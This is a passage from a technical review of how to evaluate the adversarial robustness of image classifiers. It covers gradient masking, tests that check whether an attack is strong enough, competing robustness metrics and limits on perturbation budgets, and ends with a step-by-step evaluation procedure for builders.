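Athalye and colleagues warned that their list might not cover every case of masking. A defense can also easily avoid showing some of the signs. For example, random sampling is a very weak attack on an image with thousands of inputs. If random changes cause an error only once in a billion tries, as in the earlier example, 100,000 samples will almost certainly produce no errors, even where a single gradient step would cause one.

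Researchers nevertheless began to treat the absence of all five signs as evidence that a defence did not depend on masking. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) cites eight papers that did so and presents a counterexample, Parametric Noise Injection (PNI). PNI adds random noise inside a network each time it runs, and adversarial training adjusts the amount. Its designers had reported that it showed none of the five signs.

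Popovic and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on 100 ImageNet classes and attacked it with ten steps of PGD at a budget of 4/255. The network had 50.94% accuracy after ordinary adversarial training and 60.60% with noise added to its weights. But the noisy network's accuracy fell to 44.50% when they averaged each gradient over 25 draws of the noise, as Expectation over Transformation does. The noise had made the network slightly easier to fool, although the first attack made it look almost ten points more robust. In all 16 comparisons, across two architectures and two budgets, the network with noise did worse under the averaged PGD attack than the network without it.

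PNI probably passed because it masks the gradients only partly. A noisy gradient still points roughly the right way, so PGD benefits from more steps and a larger budget, and it beats attacks that don't use gradients. This counterexample is limited, however, because Popovic and colleagues took the claim that PNI passes the checklist from the PNI designers' paper and report no checks of their own on the ImageNet networks they attacked.

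### What a gradient-free comparison can establish

Testers still use these signs. In November 2026, *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* compared black-box and white-box attacks to check for masking in kernel machines, which classify an input by its similarity to each training example. The black-box attack, SPSA (Simultaneous Perturbation Stochastic Approximation), shifts every pixel up or down at random by a small amount, shifts them all the opposite way, and compares the two losses. It averages over several such pairs to estimate the gradient.

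SPSA did worse than PGD on nearly every model. For one kernel machine on FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, accuracy at a budget of 8/255 was 66.33% under PGD and 78.63% under SPSA. The study concludes that these models do not mask their gradients.

The comparison doesn't support such a firm conclusion, because SPSA was very weak here. It used only 16 pairs for most models, and the images have 784 pixels. If all the slopes are the same size, an estimate from 16 pairs gets the direction right for only about 56% of the pixels:

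```
true slope of each pixel                          1
standard deviation of the estimate                √(783/16)  ≈  7
share of pixels with the correct sign             Φ(1/7)  ≈  0.56
progress per step, compared with true gradient    0.56 − 0.44  ≈  0.11
```

Each SPSA step therefore makes about 11% of the progress of a step along the true gradient. If masking halved PGD's progress, PGD would still easily outperform SPSA. All the attacks on images also used the cross-entropy loss, so a model that flattened this loss would have weakened both PGD and SPSA.

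When SPSA lowers accuracy further than PGD does, the evidence is much stronger, because the adversarial examples it finds are real. This happened with classifiers that approximate a Laplacian kernel by adding up thousands of random waves. On KMNIST, a set of handwritten Japanese characters, PGD left one of them with 84.62% accuracy at a perturbation size of 8/255, while SPSA left it with 30.12%, so PGD had missed adversarial examples for more than half of the images.

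The study attributes the masking to the waves' frequencies, which come from a distribution with many extreme values. A wave's steepest slope is its height times its frequency, so a wave with a height of 0.01 and a frequency of 1,000 has slopes of up to 10 but changes the output by at most 0.02. A few such waves can dominate the gradient without affecting where the adversarial examples are. SPSA compares points further apart, which largely averages these waves out.

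### Measuring how badly gradients mislead

The warning signs give yes-or-no answers. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* proposed five numerical measures, partly so that builders could compare networks and partly to save the cost of strong attacks:

- the average size of the loss gradient;
- the error in predicting a logit at the end of an attack from its slope at the original image;
- how well the gradient at the image lines up with the gradient at the nearest point on the decision boundary, as estimated by an attack called DeepFool;
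- how well the change found by FGSM lines up with the change found by ten steps of PGD;
- how well the changes from consecutive PGD steps line up with each other.

The last three use cosine similarity, which is 1 for two changes in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles. If the gradient at the original image is a good guide, FGSM and PGD should change the image in roughly the same direction, and PGD should not keep changing direction between steps.

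The paper recommends comparing FGSM with PGD and comparing consecutive PGD steps. At 8/255, the FGSM–PGD similarity was 0.45 for Adversarial Interpolation and 0.48 for Feature Scatter, but at least 0.65 for the nine other published defences. The similarity between consecutive PGD steps was about 0.30 for the same two defences and at least 0.53 for the others. Both measures were therefore lowest for the two defences that had also looked suspicious in the attacks.

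But an ordinary undefended ResNet-18 scored even lower, 0.06 and 0.04, although PGD fooled it on every image. Its loss surface is strongly curved, so the first gradient poorly predicts where PGD ends up. A low score therefore shows that the gradient changes direction quickly, which may or may not stop an attack. The paper recommends comparing a network only with a trusted robust network of the same architecture.

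The validation is also partly circular, because the paper judged each measure by how well it tracked the accuracy gap between FGSM and a stronger attack, and one of the recommended measures directly compares FGSM with PGD. None of the cosine measures works on a staircase function either, because a gradient of zero has no direction.

### Six indicators of attack failure

A builder who suspects a weak attack also needs to know what to fix. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, examine the attack's progress on each image for six known problems, and suggest a remedy for each:

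| Problem | How the software detects it | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unusable gradient | The gradient is zero, or computing it causes an error | BPDA |
| Unstable loss | The loss changes by 10% or more on average at 100 random points within an ℓ2 distance of 0.001 | Average the gradients |
| Lost success | The attack found an adversarial example but returned a later point that isn't one | Return the best point found |
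| Unfinished search | The last ten steps still gave at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | More steps or larger ones |
| Failed transfer | The result fools the simplified model used in the attack but not the real one | Include the whole defence in the attack |
| Unlimited failure | The attack fails even with no limit on the change | Another loss |

A simple programming mistake can cause a successful attack to be recorded as a failure. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in the four most widely used Python attack libraries returned the final point of the search, even if an earlier point had fooled the model.

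They then repeated the published tests of seven defences on 100 images each, and fixed the problems that the indicators reported:

| Defence | Problems detected in the original test | Accuracy in the original test | After repairs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Defensive distillation | Unusable gradient, unlimited failure | 95% | 1% |
| k-winners-take-all | Unstable loss, lost success, unfinished search, unlimited failure | 67% | 9% |
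| Input transformations | Unstable loss, lost success, unfinished search | 32% | 0% |
| Ensemble diversity | Unfinished search, unlimited failure | 48% | 0% |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength | Unfinished search, unlimited failure | 77% | 1% |
| JPEG compression | Unusable gradient, failed transfer | 74% | 1% |
| Deep Neural Rejection | Unfinished search, unlimited failure | 75% | 3% |

PGD triggered no indicators on an undefended network, where it reduced accuracy to 0%, or on an adversarially trained one, where it reduced accuracy to 48%. On k-winners-take-all, two indicators stayed on even after the repairs to the attack, which suggested that the measured accuracy of 9% was still too high. It probably was, since Tramèr and colleagues had reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained version of that defence to 0.16%.

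The same experiments show why a tester shouldn't rely on a single standard attack. Against defensive distillation, APGD left accuracy at 99% with the cross-entropy loss and 0% with the DLR loss. Against the defense from "Turning a Weakness into a Strength", it left accuracy at 3% with cross-entropy and 68% with DLR. Against JPEG compression, neither loss brought accuracy below 51%.

Pintor and colleagues also checked six recent defences, most of them from RobustBench. APGD with no limit on perturbation size failed on between two and ten of ten images, depending on the defence, and they called all six evaluations unreliable. That seems too strong for at least one defence, a network by Carmon and others trained with additional unlabelled images. In *Measuring the False Sense of Security*, plain PGD without a limit reduced the same defence to 0% accuracy. APGD's failure without a limit was therefore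 a problem with the attack in that particular test, and it may have had little effect on the result at the normal budget.

The remedies are only partly automatic. Software can increase the number of steps, but somebody has to choose a new loss or work out how to include a detector in the attack. Pintor and colleagues compare their method to software testing, which can reveal known kinds of bug but can't show that a program has none. Similarly, a stronger attack may succeed even if no indicator is triggered.

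### Comparing attacks with the best known result

Another way to check an attack is to compare it with others. AttackBench (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, *Evaluating the Evaluators*, 2025) ran 102 attacks on nine networks trained on CIFAR-10 or ImageNet. Each attack had the same limit on forward and backward passes through the network.

For each network, AttackBench plots accuracy under each attack against the size of the permitted change. It then draws a combined curve from the lowest accuracy that any attack achieved at each size. An attack's score depends on the area between its curve and the combined curve, and an attack that matches the combined curve everywhere scores 100%. The overall score is the average over the networks. APGD was among the few attacks that did consistently well.

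The most useful finding for builders is that two of them could run what they believe is the same attack on the same network and reach very different conclusions because they used different software libraries. On CIFAR-10, APGD scored 90.9% in the AdvLib library but only 26% in the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, which also includes CLEVER. Cinà and colleagues attribute such differences to details like the number of restarts and the choice of loss.

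AttackBench scores an attack against the best result found so far, which may be far from the true minimum. If a network with masked gradients defeated all 102 attacks equally, they would all match that result and get the top score. AttackBench can help a builder choose a good attack implementation, but its ranking may therefore not hold for a new defence.

### Planting an adversarial example

None of these methods tests an attack on the defended network in a case where the right answer is known. Zimmermann and colleagues create such a case. Their binarization test changes the defended network slightly so that an adversarial example certainly exists, then checks whether the attack finds it. For one image x and a budget ε, the test works as follows:

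1. Draw random points around x. Most lie well inside the budget, and at least one lies exactly at distance ε.
2. Run all the points through the defended network, and record the features that reach its last layer.
3. Remove the last layer and train a new one with two classes. The image and the inner points belong to one class, and the points at distance ε belong to the other.
4. Check that the new layer classifies all these points correctly. If it can't, skip this image.
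5. Run the original attack on the new classifier, starting from x, with the same settings as in the original evaluation.
6. Record whether the attack changes the answer within the budget.

The test by Zimmermann and colleagues changes only the classifier's last layer, so any masking in the earlier layers hinders the attack just as it did in the original evaluation. Any of the points at distance ε would count as a success, so an attack that finds nothing has missed an example that exists. The attack's score is the share of images on which it succeeds, and it needs 0.95 to pass.

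The staircase gives a small example. Its rounding step serves as the part of the network that stays unchanged:

```
image and budget                x = 0.42,  ε = 0.2
inner points                    0.32 to 0.52, which round up to 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6
planted adversarial example     0.22, which rounds up to 0.3
new last layer                  class A if the rounded value is above 0.35,
                                otherwise class B
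```

PGD computes a slope of zero at 0.42, so it doesn't move and fails the test. PGD with BPDA moves left, reaches class B at 0.30 and passes. Without breaking the original classifier, the tester can discover that the original evaluation with plain PGD would have been worthless.

A test like this can be too easy. In the example, one random change in five reaches class B, so random guessing would soon pass. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore also run a random search with about as many tries as the attack had. If the attack doesn't score well above the random search, passing is only weak evidence that the attack is strong. Testers can make the test harder by adding more inner points or by moving the new decision boundary closer to the planted example.

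If the test is too hard, a good attack may fail to find the planted example even though it would work on the original network. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest version and easing it until the attack succeeds almost every time. If the attack doesn't get a nearly perfect score on any version, it has failed the test.

They ran the test at different levels of difficulty on a defence for which they knew the strength of three attacks. The designers' PGD attack had reduced the defence's accuracy to 32.32%, APGD to 8.16% and FAB to 0.71%. As the test became harder, the two weaker attacks, PGD and APGD, found the planted example less often, while FAB still found it every time.

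Defences with a detector need two tests, because an adversarial example has to fool the classifier without setting off the detector. In the first, the attack must find a planted example that the detector accepts. An attack that ignores the detector might pass this test by luck, particularly if the detector rarely flags such points. In the second, the attack must find a planted example that the detector flags. An attack that takes the detector into account should pass both.

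### Eleven failures out of thirteen

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the published evaluations of thirteen defences, all of which turned out to be much weaker than their designers had reported. Eleven of the evaluations failed the test. Other researchers had already broken nine of the defences in those eleven evaluations, but nobody had yet broken the other two.

One defence, a training method by Sarkar and others, had a reported robust accuracy of 60.15%. Its designers' attack scored only 0.04, meaning it missed the planted example on 96% of the images. Zimmermann and colleagues looked for the reason and found a bug that let the network's normalisation layers keep updating their statistics during the attack, which changed the network's behaviour. After they froze those layers and increased the PGD steps from 20 to 75, the attack scored 1.0 and reduced the original defence's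 accuracy to 1% or less.

The other was a detector by Yang and colleagues with a reported accuracy of 99%. The original attack ignored the detector and scored 0.26 and 0.63 on the two tests. Zimmermann and colleagues wrote an attack that also made the altered image's features resemble those of a normal image. It scored 0.99 and reduced accuracy to below 12%.

Two flawed evaluations passed the binarization test. The first used a sound attack wrongly. The attack pushed each image away from the class the network predicted instead of the correct class, so it sometimes corrected the network's mistakes. The binarization test can't reveal this error, because the new classifier is always right about the original image. The second evaluated Feature Scatter. Random search succeeded on more than 75% of the modified networks, and Zimmermann and colleagues could not make the test harder. The cosine measures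 flagged Feature Scatter as one of two suspect defences, so a builder who used both methods would have been warned.

An attack that fails the test can still be useful. Four of the improved attacks that had broken these defences scored below 0.95. They disproved the robustness claims, but a better attack might have reduced the accuracy further.

The method also assumes that the network ends in an ordinary linear layer. Defences that classify in another way need a modified test, which may be difficult to create for some of them. If the last layer masks gradients, replacing it for the test could remove the masking, unless the new layer works the same way. Zimmermann and colleagues suggest that designers of unusual defences should write their own tests and publish them with their results.

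### Recent cases where standard tests misled

A defence can get a very high score under AutoAttack without being robust. In *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks*, Boytsov, Joshi and Condessa (2024) put a small denoising network in front of an already trained classifier. They adversarially trained only this front end, at a very low learning rate and for at most one pass through the data. The front end left images almost unchanged but severely masked the gradients. They then combined three such models into a system that used one at random on each run.

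The table shows results for classifiers that had already undergone some adversarial training, on 500 CIFAR-10 images with changes of up to 8/255:

| Attack | One model | Random choice of three |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 95.2% | 94.4% |
| AutoAttack's gradient attacks | 92.4% | 92.4% |
| The same, then Square Attack | 41.0% | 90.8% |
| Adversarial examples made without the front end | 15.2% | 18.2% |

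Against a single model, the gradient-free Square Attack reveals the masking. Against the random ensemble, the outputs before and after a change to the input may come from different models, so comparing them doesn't reliably show which changes help, and the attack achieves almost nothing. The 90.8% result is more than 15 points above the best AutoAttack score on RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list, although RobustBench doesn't accept randomised models.

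This case is worrying because the design doesn't look suspicious. The front end has no rounding or other step without a derivative, and it includes a shortcut connection, which designers normally use to help gradients pass through a network. Random choice alone doesn't defeat AutoAttack, which worked well when Boytsov and colleagues combined three different adversarially trained networks without front ends.

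A larger budget would have revealed the problem, because the accuracy of models with the front end fell unusually slowly as the budget grew and stayed above zero even when the attacker could change every pixel to any value. The most effective attack simply made adversarial examples for the classifier without the front end and used them against the whole system. AutoAttack prints a warning when it detects randomness, but Boytsov and colleagues describe the warning as easy to miss.

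The Ensemble Everything Everywhere defence masked its gradients in two ways, through its CrossMax operation and through its randomness. Adversarial examples made on a copy of the model without CrossMax helped the attack a lot, which was a sign of masking because they should not help that much if the real model's gradients are good. The defence's final accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 differs between versions of Zhang and colleagues' paper, and the latest gives 11.3%.

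Faulty attack software can make a model look robust, just as gradient masking can. Diffusion purification adds noise to an image and then uses a generative model to remove it over many steps, which is meant to remove the malicious change too. An attack has to compute gradients through all those steps. *DiffBreak* (2025) found that testers' software had computed these gradients incorrectly, so the defence had looked more robust than it was. A tester can look for such an error by fixing the random noise, moving the image slightly along the computed gradient and comparing the actual change in the loss with the predicted change.

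Dummy-class defences also misled standard tests, because standard attacks optimise for the wrong goal against them. The network has an extra dummy class for each real one, and the deployed system treats an answer of "dummy cat" as "cat". A standard attack on a cat image tries to make any other class score higher than "cat". The easiest one to reach is often "dummy cat", which leaves the system's final answer unchanged. A sign of this problem is that the attack moves the correct class out of first place much more often than it makes the deployed system give a wrong answer. An adaptive attack has to lower the scores of both "cat" and "dummy cat".

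### Adaptive attacks by AI agents

In all four cases, somebody had to study the defence or its software to find out why the standard test had failed. AI agents may be able to do more of this work. AutoAdvExBench, a benchmark presented at ICML 2025, measures how well they can break published defences on their own. Together, the agents broke 87% of the defences presented as simplified exercises but only 37% of the real ones. The gap suggests that much of the difficulty lay in working with real research code.

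These figures date from mid-2025 and probably understate what agents can do now, because agents have become much better at programming since then. The verifier Vibecheck is one sign of this progress.

If an agent could run adaptive attacks with little effort, builders could test every new version of a model instead of waiting for specialists to take an interest. Testing would also be more independent, since designers now usually attack their own defences and have little reason to try as hard as an opponent would. A separate script could check any attack the agent reported as successful.

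An agent's failure to break the model would be as hard to interpret as any other attacker's. But the builder could also give the agent a copy of the model with a planted adversarial example, without saying which model was the copy. If the agent failed on the copy too, its failure on the real model would be very little evidence of robustness.

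## Which quantity should a designer aim for?

A designer with a reliable attack still has to choose which quantity to improve. There are at least six candidates, and the same change to a network can raise one and lower another.

| Quantity | What an improvement means | How it can improve without a real gain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success rate of one fixed attack (lower is better) | This attack finds fewer adversarial examples | Masked gradients, or training against this attack alone |
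| Robust accuracy at one ε | More images keep the right answer under every change up to ε | Training moves the nearest adversarial examples to just beyond ε |
| Average minimum distortion | The nearest adversarial examples are further away on average | A few easy images supply the whole increase |
| Curve of robust accuracy against ε | More images resist attack at the budgets where the curve rises | The curve rises only at budgets that don't matter |
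| Estimated lower bound, such as CLEVER | The margin has grown relative to the sampled slopes | Masking hides the steep slopes from the sample |
| Certified accuracy | A verifier proves more images safe | The proofs get easier but the network is no more robust |

Gradient masking can raise attack-based estimates of robust accuracy, average minimum distortion and the curve all at once. It can't change their true values, because those are properties of the classifier.

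Multiplying all the logits by 1,000 can also make a classifier look more robust without changing which inputs are adversarial. It can raise the GREAT Score and cause an attack that uses cross-entropy to fail. The CLEVER score doesn't change, because the margin and the slopes grow by the same factor.

The units of the input also affect the measured distortion. Many networks receive pixel values already divided by their standard deviation, which might be 0.25, so a pixel change of 0.03 reaches the network as 0.12. Measuring distortion at that point gives a number four times too large.

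### When the average and the threshold disagree

Take two invented models and five test images, all of which both models classify correctly. The minimum distortions are:

| Model | Minimum distortions | Mean | Median | Robust accuracy at 0.5 | Robust accuracy at 1.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 4.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 20% | 20% |
| B | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 100% | 0% |

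Model A does better on the mean and at a budget of 1.0, while model B does better on the median and at a budget of 0.5. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* accepts either the mean or the median as a summary for attacks with no fixed budget, but here they rank the two models in opposite orders.

The mean is the area under the curve of robust accuracy against ε, if misclassified images count as zero:

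```
model A     100% × 0.2  +  20% × 4.0   =  0.2 + 0.8  =  1.0
model B     100% × 0.9                 =  0.9
```

Most of model A's area comes from a single image that resists very large changes. If the builder cares only about changes up to 1.0 and stops measuring there, model A's area falls to 0.36 and model B's stays at 0.9.

Cinà and colleagues point out that this area also depends on accuracy on unaltered images, so it isn't a fair way to compare models that differ in that accuracy. A designer may well want misclassified images to count against a model. But then the area alone doesn't show whether a network became more robust or just more accurate, so the designer should also report accuracy on unaltered images.

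Research on randomized smoothing has had this problem with its own average, the average certified radius. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Average Certified Radius is a Poor Metric for Randomized Smoothing*, prove that a trivial classifier can make this average arbitrarily large. For example, a classifier that answers "cat" for every image gives the same answer however much noise the tester adds. With 100,000 noisy copies per image, its certified radius is about 3.8σ on every cat and zero on everything else. A tenth of the test images in CIFAR-10 are cats, so the average there is 0.38σ, and the builder can raise it without limit by increasing σ.

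The average also rises far more from improvements on easy images than on hard ones. Suppose the base classifier is right on a share p of an image's noisy copies. Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 0.76σ to the image's certified radius. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.6 adds only 0.25σ, even though it certifies an image that had no certificate before.

Sun and colleagues found that existing training methods raise the average certified radius but consistently make networks less robust on hard images. They then exploited this by discarding hard training images and concentrating on easy ones, and achieved the best average on CIFAR-10. They recommend reporting how p is distributed over the test images instead of the average radius.

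### Curves that cross

Göpfert, Göpfert and Hammer (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness Curves*, proposed plotting a classifier's error under attack as a function of the attack budget ε, so that nobody has to pick a single budget. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, checked 22 papers from three leading conferences and found that 12 still gave results for only one budget.

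They also proved that two curves can cross any number of times. For any finite list of budgets at which the first classifier should win, and any other list at which the second should win, there is a dataset and a pair of classifiers with exactly those results.

Crossings happen with real networks too. The table gives the accuracy under PGD of five small CIFAR-10 networks that Risse and colleagues compared, all with the same design:

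| Training method | ε = 1/255 | ε = 4/255 | ε = 8/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 40% | 1% | 0% |
| Adversarial training | 62% | 32% | 8% |
| Training to be provable | 57% | 43% | 27% |
| Large margins plus adversarial training | 58% | 37% | 16% |
| Large margins in several norms | 46% | 26% | 9% |

Adversarial training is the best method at 1/255 and the worst of the four defences at 8/255. Researchers commonly use all three budgets, so a paper that reported a single column could have recommended either adversarial training or training to be provable, depending on which one it reported. The exact order is less certain, since the researchers ran PGD with a library's default settings and a stronger attack might change it.

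A single budget also makes a poor training target. In two of the networks that Risse and colleagues tested, one trained on MNIST and one on Fashion-MNIST, the slope of the curve changed at about ε = 0.1, the budget used in training. They suggest this could be overfitting, with training pushing the decision boundary just past 0.1 and no further. Measuring robust accuracy only at 0.1 would miss this change in slope.

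The curve is therefore the most informative of the six quantities. But when two classifiers' curves cross, neither classifier is more robust at every perturbation budget, so the designer has to decide which budgets matter.

### Estimates and proofs as targets

An estimated lower bound is a poor training target. It depends on slopes at sampled points, and training may lower those slopes while making the network much steeper elsewhere. The estimate is more useful if nobody has optimised the network for it.

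Certified accuracy doesn't have this weakness. If it rises and the verifier is sound, the builder can guarantee the answer on more images. But a designer who aims only for certified accuracy may give up a lot of robustness that nobody can yet prove. RobustBench's leading CIFAR-10 network is probably much more robust than the best certified one, although its certified accuracy could be close to zero.

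The certificates also cover only the images the builder ran the verifier on. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* contrasts this with proofs in cryptography, which cover every future use of a system. A certified accuracy of 35% on a test set is good evidence about new images of the same kind, but certifying any particular new image requires running the verifier on it.

A sensible target is high true robust accuracy across the perturbation budgets that matter, with a minimum accuracy on unaltered images. Attacks give an upper bound on robust accuracy and proofs give a lower bound, so the designer should try to raise both bounds and narrow the gap between them.

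### The bare network or the deployed classifier

The designer also has to decide whether to measure the robust accuracy of the bare network or of the full defence, including any input processing. Weng and colleagues want to know the robustness of the bare network, so that a designer gets no credit for input processing that only hides the gradients. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* takes the view of a security evaluator, whose attacks have access to the full defence, so the designer gets credit for input processing only if it removes adversarial examples rather than just making them harder to find.

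Input processing can remove adversarial examples without masking anything. Suppose the processing step turns every picture grey before a colour network sees it. In this invented example, the picture has one pixel with a red value r and a green value g, both 0.5:

```
margin of the bare network     0.2 − 4(r − g) − (average of r and g − 0.5)

attack on the bare network     raise r and lower g by 0.025
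                               margin  0.2 − 4 × 0.05 − 0  =  0

after the grey step            r and g both equal their average, so r − g = 0
attack on the whole system     raise r and g by 0.2
                               margin  0.2 − 0 − 0.2  =  0
```

The minimum ℓ∞ distortion is 0.025 for the bare network and 0.2 for the deployed classifier. The grey step has an exact gradient, so an attacker can backpropagate through it without BPDA. Fooling the deployed classifier really does take eight times as much distortion, because the grey step removes colour tints before they reach the network. A designer who measured only the bare network would underestimate the deployed classifier's robustness.

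The opposite can happen too: in the earlier rounding example, the deployed classifier was far easier to fool than the bare network's slopes suggested.

Let h be the input processing and f the network. The minimum distortion of the deployed classifier at an image x equals that of the bare network at h(x) if two conditions hold:

- The processing never moves two images further apart. A small change to the uploaded image is then no larger when it reaches the network, so the deployed classifier is at least as robust as the bare network.
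- An attacker can produce any small change to the network's input by making an equally small change to the upload. The deployed classifier is then no more robust than the bare network.

Adding a constant to every pixel satisfies both conditions, and coarse rounding satisfies neither. The grey step satisfies only the first, because no upload can produce a tint at the network's input.

Whether they hold can depend on the norm. Suppose h shrinks a photograph by averaging blocks of four pixels. To change one averaged pixel by t, the attacker can change all four originals by t. This change has size t in ℓ∞, so the attacker needs the same ℓ∞ distance against the deployed classifier as against the bare network, except where some pixels are already at 0 or 1. In ℓ2 the same change has size 2t, so the attacker needs twice the distance on the original photograph.

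If a system will be attacked, its designer should aim for robustness in the deployed classifier, including any processing around the network, because that is what the attacker faces. Measuring the network alone is also useful because it helps show where the robustness comes from. If a network has 5% robust accuracy on its own and 60% with its processing, the processing accounts for nearly all of the apparent robustness, and the designer should attack that step hardest. Such steps, from JPEG compression to diffusion purification, have a poor record.

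The bare network is also the better target for a designer who is comparing training methods or supplying a network for others to put behind their own processing. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* lists several reasons for studying adversarial examples, such as measuring progress towards human abilities, and only one of them, defence against attackers, is about a particular deployed system.

### How large ε can usefully be

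Aiming for robustness at a larger ε makes sense only up to a point. With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any image into plain grey. Whatever class the classifier assigns to the grey image is wrong for images of every other class. With ten equally common classes, no classifier can then have more than 10% robust accuracy, and a classifier that always answers "cat" reaches this maximum.

The data set gives a tighter limit. Risse and colleagues measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between two images of different classes as 0.88 for MNIST, 0.27 for CIFAR-10 and 0.07 for a set of German traffic signs. An unavoidable trade-off starts at half this distance, not at roughly the full distance as they state. The image midway between the two is within half the distance of both, so any label the classifier assigns to it is wrong for at least one of them. For the closest pair of traffic signs, the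 limit is about 0.035, or 9/255, barely above the common budget of 8/255.

The true label can change well before that limit. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) looked for small changes that alter which digit a person sees without changing the classifier's output. For each of 100 MNIST digits, their program took training images of other digits, shifted and rotated them slightly, and chose the closest match. It then moved the original towards that match as far as the perturbation budget allowed. One of the researchers also altered digits by hand in an image editor. The team showed the results to 40 people and counted a label as changed if at least 70% agreed on a new one.

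| ℓ∞ budget | Labels changed by the program | Labels changed by hand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.4 | 37% | 88% |

Both budgets are below 0.44, half the smallest distance between classes in MNIST. Distances between images in a data set therefore give only a rough upper limit on ε, because a data set leaves out most images that people could recognise.

These changes expose a problem with certification. One network had a certified accuracy of 87% at a budget of 0.4. On the digits altered by the program, it gave the original label 96% of the time but matched the human labels only 63% of the time. On the digits altered by hand, it matched the human labels 12% of the time. The proof was correct, but it guaranteed that the network would still label a digit as a 3 after someone had turned it into a 5.

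More robustness at such budgets can make a classifier worse. On the altered digits that people relabelled at a budget of 0.3, an undefended network agreed with the new labels 33% of the time, while a network adversarially trained at 0.3 never did. Tramèr and colleagues also found that training at higher budgets led to less agreement with people. Even networks trained at budgets below 0.1 did worse than an undefended one. Rotating and shifting the training images helped, but not enough to close the gap.

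They argue that no choice of ε can fix this completely, because ℓp norms don't measure what people see. A perfect measure would always put images of the same class closer together than images of different classes. With such a measure, one could classify any image correctly by finding its nearest labelled example, so finding the measure is as hard as the classification task.

MNIST is an easy data set on which classifiers can resist very large changes, but even the usual CIFAR-10 budget of 8/255 can make an image's original class unrecognisable. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, using their own network, which leads RobustBench with 73.71%. Under AutoAttack, it misclassified 2,629 of the 10,000 test images, including 632 that it got wrong even without an attack. Three members of the team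 and GPT-4 labelled the attacked versions of these images and judged 727 invalid because the original class was no longer recognisable. In 39% of the invalid images, most of the people saw the same wrong class as the network.

If people would have classified the other 7,371 images correctly, their average accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. Formulas that the researchers had separately fitted to their training results predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, however large the network and training set became. Excluding the invalid images raises the network's score from 73.71% to 79.49%.

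The exact ceiling is uncertain because there were only three human raters, all from the research team, but 100% at 8/255 is clearly not the right goal. Testing at 8/255 can still show that a network scoring 74% is more robust than one scoring 60%. As scores approach 90%, further gains may increasingly come from the network ignoring changes that people would notice.

### Several kinds of attack at once

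The choice of norm can also reverse a ranking. Risse and colleagues found that one network was more robust than another at an ℓ∞ budget of 2/255 but less robust at an ℓ2 budget of 0.1.

Göpfert and colleagues point out that a classifier that resists every ℓ∞ change up to some size also resists every ℓ2 change up to the same size, because the ℓ2 size of a change is never smaller than its ℓ∞ size. This guarantee covers very little in practice, so it is a weak reason to use only ℓ∞. Robustness at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 covers ℓ2 changes of up to 0.031, while a common ℓ2 budget for CIFAR-10 is 0.5.

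Real attackers aren't limited to ℓp norms either. *MultiRobustBench* (Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues, 2023) tested 16 defended CIFAR-10 networks against nine kinds of attack at 20 strengths each. Besides ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ changes, the attacks included shifting colours, moving pixels slightly and stretching the image like rubber. For each attack, they expressed each network's accuracy as a percentage of the accuracy of a ResNet-18 trained against exactly that attack.

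The best average score was 67.76, but the best worst-case score was only 3.30. Every network had at least one attack against which it did worse than random guessing. The three networks with the best worst-case scores ranked fourth, fifth and sixth by average score.

Some changes raised the average score but not the worst-case score. Training one kind of network for longer raised its average score but lowered its worst-case score, mainly because it became weaker against the stretching attack. Adding a million synthetic training images raised the average score and left the worst-case score about the same.

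More recently, Talluri (2026), in *AUTO-ART*, also reported a large gap between average and worst-case robustness across several norms, 23.5 percentage points on leading CIFAR-10 networks. This is a single researcher's test of a new tool, so the exact figure needs confirmation.

The average is suitable only if the designer knows how often each kind of attack will occur. An attacker who can choose will use whichever kind works, which may differ from image to image. Dai and colleagues' worst-case score applies one kind of attack to all the images, so even 3.30 may overstate robustness. A designer facing such an attacker should count an image as robust only if it survives every kind of attack on the list.

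*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* defends ℓp budgets as a starting point, arguing that a classifier that fails under them will almost certainly fail against more realistic attacks. Passing an ℓp test doesn't show that a classifier would withstand those attacks.

### A procedure for a builder

A builder can combine attacks, estimates and proofs as follows:

1. Fix the threat. Write down what the attacker wants, what they know and which changes they can make. In malware detection, for instance, only one direction may matter, since an attacker wants harmful programs to pass as harmless. For images, choose the norm and the range of ε, and show people a sample of images altered by the largest amount to check that the labels still hold.
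2. Fix the object. Usually this is the whole deployed system, including its input processing, its randomness and the numerical precision it runs at. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends a single command that runs the complete defence on an image.
3. Run an adaptive attack. Start with a standard suite, then adapt the attack to every part of the system that could mask gradients. For each image, keep the smallest successful change that any attack found. If one attack fools images 1 to 30 out of 100 and another fools images 21 to 50, each leaves 70% accuracy, but together they leave 50%.
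4. Test the attack. Check the warning signs, and plant an adversarial example to see whether the attack finds it. If it doesn't, repair the attack and run it again.
5. Compute a proved lower bound wherever a verifier can handle the system. For large networks this may be possible only at small budgets, or not at all.
6. Compute an estimated lower bound and compare it with the attack. If the estimate is larger than a successful change, the estimate is wrong. If it is much smaller, there may be a closer adversarial example, and the image deserves more attack time.
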